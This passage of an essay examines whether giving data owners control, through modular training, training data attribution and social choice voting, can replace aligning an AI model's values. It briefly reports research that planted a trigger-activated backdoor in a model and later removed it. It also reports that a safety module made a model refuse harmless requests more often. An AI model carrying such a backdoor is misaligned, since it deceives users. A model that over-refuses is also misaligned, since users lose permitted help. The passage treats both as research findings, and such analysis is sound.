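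Each owner also makes its own row of the router's table. The row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, which roughly summarises what they are about. The owner then adjusts the row while training the expert. To merge the modules, the developer puts the experts side by side and stacks the rows. A token that resembles the hospital's documents will then score highly on the hospital's row.

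If the hospital wants to leave, the developer deletes its expert and its row. No other part of the model has trained on the hospital's records, so this removes their influence without retraining or guesswork. That meets the first premise almost exactly. However, in an optional last step, the developer tunes all the rows together on public documents, which a classifier has chosen for their resemblance to the owners' private data. After that step, a faint trace of the hospital's records could remain in the other rows. Skipping the step lowers the average score in the main test only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

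For that test, Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They then added seven modules, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts, and trained each on 50 billion tokens. Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one. Maths improved most, from 8.2 to 48.5. One team collected all the data, so the seven data owners were hypothetical.

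Keeping the sources apart can lower performance. In a smaller test with four data sets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used twice as much computing power. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo, the jointly trained model got through only half the data and scored 46.3. A hospital consortium that can't legally pool its records would probably readily accept a somewhat lower score.

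To test opting out, the team removed the news module. The model got worse at writing news, and its other scores hardly changed. But most of its ability to write news had come from other data. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing even though the team had taken news articles out of its training data, and the full model scored 80.7. Similarly, if the hospital withdrew its protocols, the assistant could still give fluent advice about painkillers that it learned from the public web. The hospital controls only what its records add to an answer, which may be a small part of it. That is enough for consent, but it does not let a contributor decide how the assistant behaves.

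Owners may also worry that somebody could recover their documents from a module. Shi and colleagues gave three models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths data and generated ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation nearly matched the original. The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its maths module and 1.6% for a separate model trained on the maths data. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the documents and presumably guessed some predictable passages. The maths data were the smallest set and the model went through them three times, so the rates for other sets are probably lower. Even so, 0.7% of a hospital's patient records would be a serious leak, and Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. OpenMined's copy problem also applies to any module that somebody has downloaded.

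FlexOlmo's task categories cover general knowledge, reading, reasoning, maths, code, scientific literature, and writing news and poems, but none measures safety. Shi and colleagues suggest that an operator could switch on a module trained on toxic text for toxicity researchers and off for the public, but they didn't test this. Whoever builds the public model also sets the shared layers, which data owners must keep frozen. The router often sends specialised text to the public expert as well. In effect, data owners add knowledge to a model whose general behaviour the builder has already fixed.

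Later work also finds that knowledge fits well into modules. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how a Danish team shrank most of FlexOlmo's modules, leaving a model with less than a third of the parameters that still beat a full-size version. Modules for factual knowledge could shrink further than modules for reasoning. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) confined dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. According to the paper's Alignment Forum cross-post, one such model could replace several models that were each trained without one category of dangerous data. This held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the work is preliminary and Anthropic has not used it in its products. The method controls what a model knows, but a model that doesn't know how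 to make a pathogen may still be willing to help someone make one.

### BAR: separate modules in post-training

A model's behaviour comes largely from post-training, and Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the modular approach to that stage in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. Using a method called Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), they started with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already chat and follow instructions, and added modules for maths, code, safety and tool use, which means calling other software such as a search engine. The safety module learned from examples of refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

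As in FlexOlmo, each module was trained alongside a frozen anchor. The maths and code modules were trained further on large bodies of text, then on demonstrations, and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The tool-use and safety modules were trained only on demonstrations.

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing all the shared layers failed here. A model calls a tool by writing special tokens, and it can't learn new tokens if its embeddings and output layer never change. The tool-use module scored 20.3 with those layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen, while a model with no tool training scored 19.6. Reinforcement learning in maths made no progress until the team unfroze the shared layers. Morrison and colleagues think freezing failed because pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feedforward networks can hold, while post-training changes broader behaviour, including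 what the model attends to. They therefore froze the shared layers for the extra text training, unfroze the embeddings and output layer for demonstrations, and unfroze everything for reinforcement learning.

This left each module with its own version of the shared layers. To merge them, the team took the average:

shared layers = (version 1 + version 2 + version 3 + version 4) ÷ 4

This is a small-scale example of OpenMined's addition problem. If the hospital had trained one of the four modules, deleting its expert would leave its contribution in the average. A developer who has kept all four versions can fix this by averaging the other three and retraining the router, but the hospital would have to trust the developer to do so. Training BAR's router also requires pooling about 5% of the demonstrations from every subject, so the hospital would have to hand over some of its data.

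BAR works well as engineering. The combined model averaged 49.1 across seven categories, compared with 47.8 for a single model whose post-training was repeated on all the new data and 50.5 for one whose extra text training was repeated as well. Replacing an old code module with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and moved no other category by more than two points, which is good evidence that skills can have their own modules.

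The team also added the modules one at a time and measured safety at each step. The safety score is the average of five tests. Four concern harmful requests or attempts to trick the model, and the fifth checks that the model still answers harmless requests.

| Modules in the model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 |
| Maths | 69.5 |
| Maths, code | 72.4 |
| Maths, code, tool use | 74.9 |
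| Maths, code, tool use, safety | 94.0 |

The safety module raised the score by 19 points, so conduct can have its own module. But it also lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 98.8 to 88.0. A medical assistant with this module might refuse ordinary questions about doses more often.

The earlier rows of the table fit the first premise less well. More than half of the total gain in safety came before the safety module was added, from modules for maths, code and tool use. This is partly because the team mixed general demonstrations into every module's training data to preserve the modules' conversational ability. The maths module scored 43.2 on safety when it was trained on maths demonstrations alone, and 72.7 when it was trained with the general mix. The paper's appendix lists the data for each subject but not the contents of the general mix, so it is unclear whether the mix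 included examples of refusals. The mix can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model was also trained on it and scored only 51.3.

Even without the general mix, data on other subjects changed the model's safety. Maths demonstrations lowered the safety score by 8 points from its starting level, and tool-use demonstrations raised it by 22. But the tool-use demonstrations also lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 100 to 62.8. Presumably nobody chose the maths problems or the tool calls for their effect on refusals. A publisher of maths textbooks who joined such a scheme could change how the assistant responds to a dangerous request without intending to or finding out.

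BAR is better evidence about engineering than about contributor control. One team built every module, chose the general mix and trained the router, so the experiment doesn't show how modules from rival owners would combine. It also adds a safety module but never removes one. The score of 74.9 is a fair guess at what the model would score if a developer rebuilt it without the safety module. Deleting the module from the finished model could give a different result, because the shared layers and the router have already adjusted to it. People also assembled the safety data to teach refusals, which is alignment work even if it sits in a separate module.

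### Tracing an answer back to its data

Most models have no separate module for each data owner, so a contributor who wants to know how its data affected the model's behaviour has to rely on training data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if the developer removed or reweighted a training example.

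Influence functions estimate this change without the expense of retraining. For a training example z and a question z′, the standard formula is

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. ∇L(z) shows how the training example pulls on the parameters, and ∇L(z′) shows how sensitive the answer is to each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move if the example were removed.

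A model with a single parameter shows both the idea and its weakness. Suppose it predicts how many days back pain lasts, and is trained with squared error on three patients whose pain lasted 1, 2 and 6 days. It predicts the average, 3. The third patient pulls the prediction up in proportion to 6 − 3 = 3 and has a third of the total weight, so the influence function estimates that removing that patient would lower the prediction by 1, to 2. Retraining on the other two patients gives 1.5. The estimate is off because the formula assumes a tiny change, and removing one patient in three is a big one. With thousands of patients, the error would be negligible.

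The formula is harder to apply to large models. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers of neural networks usually stop training before then, and nobody can compute H exactly for models that large. Removing one example at a time is also the wrong test for many purposes. If the hospital and the publisher both warn against ibuprofen, removing either warning may change nothing, so each would seem to have had no influence, even though removing both could change the answer completely.

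Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the right data. They trained two small models, one with the sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern and one without them. In cases that only the first model got right, those sentences had evidently made the difference, so the researchers checked whether influence functions identified them. For one grammatical pattern, the use of words like "few" after "there are", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the figure was at most 35% with a general collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia.

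Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For a fact such as the capital of France, most of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only Paris or only France. The models also seem to have learned many facts indirectly. Removing the sentences that stated the facts lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, from about 20%. So even a plain fact may have no single source that attribution methods could identify. These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite found similar difficulties in models with up to 35 billion parameters. In that work, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30% to 55% of cases.

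How much influence a data source appears to have also depends on how influence is defined. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that influence rankings, even when computed exactly, can change depending on whether researchers remove an example or give it more weight, and on which aspect of the answer they measure. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on science questions, some of which had wrong answers or mismatched explanations. Methods that measured the model's final answer were good at finding the wrong answers. Methods that measured its explanation did little better than chance at that, but were better at finding the mismatched explanations. A hospital that wants to know whether it influenced the assistant's advice would therefore have to specify whether it means the drug, the dose or the warning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment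 of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view. Having several methods also leaves room for someone to pick the one that suits their claim.

Li and colleagues also report the result that best supports the first premise. They planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the model give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. It worked 81% of the time. They then used their best combination of method and measurement to rank the training examples by estimated influence on the backdoor. When they removed the top tenth of the training data and retrained the model, the backdoor's success rate dropped to about 5%, while accuracy on normal questions hardly changed. This was a favourable case for attribution, though, because the team had planted the behaviour in a limited set of examples that all taught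 the same rule.

Most contributors could not run such a test. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that an outsider who knows the type of architecture can train a substitute model and get reasonable estimates from it. Without that knowledge, attribution failed, even when the outsider could query the real model. The study also assumes that the outsider has all the training data, which the hospital would not have. Checking the results also takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in language models, retraining to validate the attributions took about 5,700 GPU hours. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution for language models largely unsolved and notes that commercial developers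 don't disclose their training data.

### Knowledge, conduct and the shared layers

The evidence suggests that a model's knowledge can be divided by data source more easily than its general conduct. Developers can put a source's knowledge in a module and remove it later with little effect on the rest of the model. But post-training shapes conduct by changing the shared layers, and data about one subject can alter how a model behaves on others.

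There are exceptions on both sides. Sindlinger and colleagues found that small models pick up facts from scattered hints, and Li and colleagues traced a bad behaviour to the examples behind it. The most important factor seems to be whether one source supplied something that no other source did. The hospital's own protocol for a rare drug probably meets that condition. The rule against ibuprofen probably does not, since it appears on thousands of web pages, and the habit of asking about a patient's kidneys before recommending anything probably does not either.

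Defenders of contributor control can accept this and reply that shared skills, such as grammar, need no owner. Wührl and colleagues similarly argue that a newsworthy claim needs attribution but a common fact such as "grass is green" doesn't. OpenMined's design reserves a shared section for shared material like this. A hospital that wants to keep insurers from using its records loses nothing if the assistant learned to write clear English from everybody's data.

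The reply is sound for consent and payment, but the shared part also determines much of how the model behaves, so someone still has to decide what goes into it. In FlexOlmo, whoever trained the public model made those decisions, and in BAR, the team that chose the general mix did. If a user asks how to sedate a relative without her noticing, those decisions may affect the answer more than anything the hospital does with its module.

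Defenders could go further and propose that contributors govern the shared layers together, for example by voting on which general demonstrations to include. That would take the decision away from the developer, but the hospital would have one vote on the assistant's conduct instead of control over its own effect. The result would depend on how the scheme combined the contributors' votes.

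## Whether contributors' combined choices produce aligned behaviour

The second premise of the substitution claim is that contributors' combined choices make the model behave acceptably. This could be false even if each contributor perfectly controlled its own effect on the model, because the hospital, the publisher and the patient forum want different things, and the woman with kidney disease gets only one answer.

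A scheme could let contributors decide whether their data is used, rate the assistant's answers, or vote on the rules it should follow. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has results on all three. Many of the best-known results are discouraging, though some matter less for a medical assistant than they seem to.

### Permissions over one's own data

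Permissions seem the easiest to combine because, under ABC, each owner decides only about its own data and nobody has to vote. But the economist Amartya Sen found in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that arrangements like this can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one.

Sen was writing about personal liberty. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. His liberty condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one such matter. The Pareto principle requires that society prefer one outcome to another if everybody does. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both conditions for every possible set of preferences.

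Suppose a drug firm that makes a new painkiller joins the medical assistant's contributors. The firm has data from its own trials, and the hospital has records of patients who took the drug. A user asks whether the drug would suit him. The assistant can answer from the hospital's data or the firm's data, or it can give no answer and send him to a doctor.

The hospital would like him to see a doctor, but if the assistant has to answer, it trusts its own records more than the firm's trials. The firm wants people to hear about the drug, and it knows that they believe hospitals more readily than manufacturers. Their rankings are therefore:

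- Hospital: no answer > hospital's data > firm's data
- Firm: hospital's data > firm's data > no answer

Each owner now decides whether to offer its own data or leave the question unanswered. The hospital prefers no answer, so it refuses. The firm prefers an answer, so it agrees, and the user gets an answer from the firm's data. Yet both owners would rather he had got one from the hospital's. If the scheme tries to respect that shared preference as well as the two owners' rights, it ends up with a cycle:

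firm's data > no answer > hospital's data > firm's data

Sen's own example has the same structure. In the retelling in *The Liberal Paradox* (Futility Closet, 2020), a prude and a lewd man each decide whether to read a book. The lewd man ends up reading it, although both would have preferred the prude to read it.

One remedy is a deal in which the hospital releases its records and the firm keeps its trials out, which would benefit both. But once the firm's data are gone, the hospital would rather have no answer at all, so it has a reason to withdraw. A binding contract would prevent that, but it would also take away the hospital's freedom to change its mind, which is much of what ABC offers it.

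The paradox arises only when owners care about what happens with other people's data. A hospital that cared only about its own records would simply withhold them, so schemes that aim at consent or payment may rarely run into trouble. But if distributed control is to substitute for aligning the model's values, nobody else is looking after the assistant's conduct, so contributors have to care about the whole answer, including the parts that come from others. Those are the preferences that cause the conflict. Neither owner's ranking includes the user's interests, so even an outcome that both owners prefer could be bad for the user.

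### Judgments about rules

Contributors could instead vote on rules for the assistant. Suppose a user asks how many days he can safely go without food, and three contributors vote on what to do.

| | The request is medical | Medical requests get full answers | Answer this request in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes | No | No |
| Publisher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forum | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

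The hospital thinks the request is medical and that a doctor should deal with it. The publisher thinks it is medical and deserves a full answer. The forum thinks medical questions deserve full answers, but it regards fasting as a lifestyle choice that the assistant should leave alone. Each contributor's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other, because two of the three think the request is medical, two think medical requests should get full answers, and two think this request shouldn't get one.

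Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to the study of court cases, where three judges might vote on whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether she is liable. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit first analysed the problem mathematically in 2002. They proved that it extends beyond majority voting to any procedure that accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all contributors alike, and settles each statement by the same method, using only the votes on that statement. Any such procedure will sometimes produce verdicts that contradict each other or leave a question open.

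The scheme could resolve this in two simple ways. It could accept the majority's view on the first two statements and deduce that the assistant should answer in full, or it could hold a vote only on what to do, in which case the assistant would decline. The contributors and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the behaviour depends on who chose the procedure.

When the public writes principles for a model, it usually votes on general statements and the model works out what they imply. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies legal theory to alignment, objects to leaving this interpretation to the AI system. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that participants should also discuss how the principles apply to specific examples. That would give the model better guidance. People would then be voting on both rules and cases, which would also expose the discursive dilemma,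 but it is better to discover a contradiction before training.

### Ratings of answers

Ratings avoid some of this, because contributors compare finished answers and don't have to agree on reasons. Their ratings can still conflict, leaving no clear winner. For example, contributors might disagree about whether the assistant should respond to the question about painkillers with a referral to a doctor, a short warning, or a full explanation.

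- Hospital: referral > warning > explanation
- Publisher: warning > explanation > referral
- Forum: explanation > referral > warning

Two of the three prefer a referral to a warning, two prefer a warning to an explanation, and two prefer an explanation to a referral. Whichever answer the assistant gives, a majority would prefer one of the others. A reward model's scores can't represent this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because scores always put the answers in order.

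The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result. His theorem, which the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* states briefly, is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings (universal domain).
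- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking (Pareto).
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).

People sometimes take Arrow's theorem as proof that collective choice is hopeless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that others think it is unreasonable to require a procedure to meet all of Arrow's conditions, and that the theorem therefore sets no important limit on what groups can decide. A scheme can also ask contributors how strong their preferences are, which rankings don't record.

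Cycles may also be less of a problem than they sound. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that, when preferences can vary freely, large collections of ratings almost certainly contain a cycle. But a cycle among three poor answers does no harm if a fourth answer beats them all.

### What a single score leaves out

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback already combine ratings, usually without choosing an aggregation rule deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule they are using. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to score every answer separately, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count:

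Borda count of answer *a* = average, over the other answers *b*, of the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b*

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a medical assistant, although critics complain that it rewards blandness.

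It is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose three of five raters prefer a referral to a full explanation, so the referral scores 0.6 and the explanation 0.4. The developer's software then adds a clumsy paraphrase of the explanation, which all five raters like slightly less than the original. The referral still beats each version 60% of the time, so its score stays at 0.6. The original explanation beats the referral 40% of the time and the paraphrase 100% of the time, so its average rises to 0.7 and it takes first place, even though no rater has changed their mind about referrals.

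Language models produce paraphrases easily, so near-duplicate answers could often get too much weight. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide what counts as close. Contributors who control only the ratings don't choose which answers they rate, and the choice of answers can determine the result.

Halpern and colleagues also report a failure in which a reward model scores one answer above another that every rater prefers. Real reward models can't score every answer separately, so they learn how much weight to give various features of a text and apply the same weights to every answer. Training picks the weights that best fit all the comparisons together, and fitting the rest may mean getting a unanimous comparison wrong. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen in a simple model of this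 kind, but they didn't show that it happens often.

A more ordinary problem is that comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns from their ratings to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may leave poorer users unable to afford college.

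The same could happen to the kidney warning. Suppose 19 of every 100 raters have kidney disease. To each of them, an answer with the warning is worth 1 and a shorter answer without it is worth 0. To each of the other 81, the shorter answer is worth 0.1 and the longer one is worth 0. On average, the answer with the warning is worth more than twice as much as the one without it (0.19 versus 0.081).

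Raters don't always choose the answer that is better for them, especially when they hardly care. In the standard model, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, raters with kidney disease choose the warning 99.3% of the time, and the others choose it 37.8% of the time. Overall, the warning wins 0.19 × 99.3% + 0.81 × 37.8% = 49.5% of comparisons. The shorter answer wins narrowly, and a model trained to maximise the score learns to leave the warning out.

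Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. They divide the average value of the best possible behaviour by the average value of the behaviour that the model learns. In the example this gives 0.19 ÷ 0.081, or about 2.3. A method's distortion is the worst ratio it can produce in any population. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

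(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. More raters don't help. A nearly even split could mean that everyone is almost indifferent, or that a minority cares a great deal and the majority very little, and single comparisons can't distinguish the two.

Standard preference learning has a weaker guarantee. For β = 5, Gölz and colleagues prove only that its distortion is at most 6.4 without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that raters would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. It achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty.

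When preferences form a cycle, Nash learning produces a lottery over responses. In the example with the referral, the warning and the explanation, the assistant would give each a third of the time. A lottery is a fair way to settle differences of taste, but a woman who asks whether a drug will damage her kidneys needs the right answer every time.

Better information helps more than a cleverer rule. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to reveal what types of people are in the population and what each type wants. Another option is to give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) adapt Nash learning so that a system can use what it knows about its users to serve overlapping groups differently. They tested it on people's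 ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been worth 1.28 times as much as what ordinary Nash learning provided, but only 1.08 times as much as what the new method provided. An assistant that knew which users had kidney disease could give the warning to all of them and to no one else.

All of these measures take people's preferences as given. If forum members prefer to hear that ibuprofen is fine, even a method with no distortion will produce an assistant that tells them so.

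The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Condorcet with the jury theorem, which applies to questions of fact. If people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. A large pool of contributors could therefore be more reliable on such questions than a developer's small team.

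The theorem also implies that when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote makes errors more likely. If each person is independently right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys without causing pain, so people who take it and feel fine may well be wrong about its safety more often than not. They also read each other's posts, so their judgements aren't independent.

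### When members of the public write the rules

These results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In the best-known practical test, members of the public drew up principles for an Anthropic model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the exercise.

The organisers recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the United States in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because training on principles couldn't give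 the model that ability.

To choose among the rest, the organisers used a rule meant to protect minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the proportion who agreed in one group multiplied by the proportion who agreed in the other. Suppose everyone in a group of 700 supports a statement, but only 30% of a group of 300 do. The statement has 79% support overall but scores only 0.3. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would narrowly miss it. The organisers chose this cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many distinct ideas as the company's.

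They then trained two models that differed only in their principles. Huang and colleagues put the overlap between the two lists at roughly half, more than Peter and Devlin's account suggests. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The public's model showed less bias than the company's in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, including disability, age and race. The two did equally well on general knowledge and maths, and raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, raters preferred the company's model in about 53% of comparisons, a lead of 22 Elo points that was only just statistically significant.

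Members of the public can write principles that work about as well as a company's, and in some ways better. This is good evidence that people who aren't experts can decide how a model should behave. The model trained on the public's principles reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the company's model did, apparently because it declined more often to give an opinion. Participants wanted an impartial assistant, not one that repeated their own views. A scheme that inferred people's wishes from their data would probably have missed this preference.

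But the experiment doesn't test contributor control as a substitute for value alignment. The participants supplied rules and had no say over anyone's data. Anthropic trained both models with its usual alignment methods, including the same human feedback on helpfulness and the same set of harmful requests. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they had no direct way to measure whether it followed the principles. Such a constitution could include both the forum's frankness and the hospital's caution without settling which should prevail when they conflict.

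The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later built a version that any group can use. *Community Models* describes trials with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. Each group wrote a constitution. For every question, the model drafted an answer, checked it against the constitution and revised it. The former prisoners wanted the assistant to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer, because what they tell a parole officer can be used against them. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

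The groups finished their constitutions but then made little use of the models. CIP thinks this is because people use chatbots alone and can tell an ordinary one what they want. It concludes that collective rules are more useful where one system serves many people who can't change it, such as a hospital's triage software. CIP also found that people agree easily on abstract values like respect but struggle to specify what these mean for a model's behaviour. This fits the findings of *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), which reports on small workshops with 12 researchers. Participants noticed misalignment as an unexpected answer or a task that had gone wrong, and seldom experienced it as a violation of an ethical principle.

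### The choice of raters and the choice of rule

A larger experiment compares the effect of who rates a model's responses with the effect of how developers combine the ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. The model had no safety training, so many responses were unpleasant. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness.

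People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated responses 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on different selections of these ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic on the study's scale than models trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement had a much larger effect. This table shows the change in toxicity compared with models that had no such training, so more negative numbers are better.

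| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Picked one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Used only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement may have worked so badly because it meant discarding most of the data. Averaging probably beat majority voting because it preserves some of the minority's concern, which a majority vote deletes. The amount of data doesn't explain that difference, since both methods leave one rating for each response. Ratings on a five-point scale also reduced toxicity by 22% more than yes-or-no ratings, as one would expect if the intensity of concern matters.

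Including people who disagree made the models safer, which is encouraging for contributor control because there need not be a trade-off between safety and inclusiveness. However, the difference between averaging and majority voting was twice as large as the difference between women's ratings and men's. A developer who gave contributors full control of the ratings but kept the choice of aggregation rule would therefore still have a great deal of influence. The study is also limited, because its largest model had 14 billion parameters and all its prompts were about gender. Toxicity is only one part of safety, since an assistant could harm a kidney patient by politely recommending ibuprofen.

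### Whether contributors represent the people affected

Even a perfect rule can only combine the choices of people who take part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled ratings of unrepresentative contractors does not reflect "society's preferences". Huang and colleagues took more care than most, but they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and they couldn't balance their sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't record it.

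Those problems arose in samples that researchers tried to make representative. A scheme based on data ownership instead gives influence to people and institutions because they hold useful data, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the people who will use the assistant. The hospital represents its patients only in that it holds their records. The forum's members like to write about their illness, and they don't include people who became too ill to post, whose experience of ibuprofen would be the most informative. Someone who has never seen a doctor or joined a forum has no data to withhold and so gets no influence.

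Representation matters less for some decisions than for others. The hospital is the right body to ask for consent to use its records, and a few specialists are a better source than a cross-section of the public on which painkillers are safe for damaged kidneys. A representative group is most important for questions of value, such as how far the assistant should respect a patient's wish to take a risk. Under the substitution claim, data owners would decide those questions.

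Developers are not very representative either. This is a central complaint of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A chart in the article shows that the more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, the less closely the answers of OpenAI's GPT to questions about values match those of local people. So contributor control could be unrepresentative and still be an improvement. But to substitute for aligning a model's values, it would have to do much more than represent people better than a few companies in California do.

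### Better rules and more discussion

Many social choice theorists would say that all this is a reason to choose aggregation rules carefully rather than give up on them. Conitzer and colleagues made that case in a 2024 position paper. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argued that disagreement will never go away, so developers should choose a principled way to combine different preferences instead of looking for one true preference.

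This is a good answer to Arrow's theorem. A designer who knows that no rule has every desirable property can decide which property the medical assistant can give up. A Borda count would probably be good enough for matters of tone. It might be better to let any of several medical bodies veto an answer about dangerous doses, even though this makes the assistant less helpful. Huang and colleagues' rule is a compromise between the two, since one group's strong opposition can block a principle but a few individuals can't.

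The reply is less useful to someone defending the substitution claim. To decide that doses need a veto and tone doesn't, the designer has to judge which mistakes are worse, which is a value judgment. Contributors could vote on the aggregation rule, but they would need another rule for that vote. People usually stop this regress by accepting some procedure as fair enough, as countries do with constitutions. Contributors to a medical assistant could do the same, but they would then be deliberately deciding how the assistant ought to behave, which is value alignment.

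Another reply is that social choice theory treats preferences as fixed, but people change their minds when they talk to each other. If the forum's members heard from a kidney specialist, many would probably stop recommending ibuprofen, and the conflict with the hospital would disappear without a vote. Discussion can also reduce disagreement to a single dimension, such as how cautious the assistant should be. If everyone has a favourite point on that scale and likes options less the further they are from it, majority voting can't produce a cycle.

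Tang gives the example of AI-generated advertisements that impersonated celebrities and defrauded people across Taiwan in 2024. The government sent 200,000 text messages at random asking citizens what to do, and 447 people who mirrored the population discussed the problem in groups of ten. They looked for ideas that people with different views could all find reasonable. According to Tang, new laws had unanimous support in parliament within months, and the advertisements had disappeared by 2025.

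Tang wants AI alignment to work in a similar way, with continual input from the people a system affects. One model is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Developers could reward a language model in the same way for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. Tang acknowledges objections about efficiency, the effort of coordination and whether the resulting values would be coherent, and describes Community Notes as "far from perfect".

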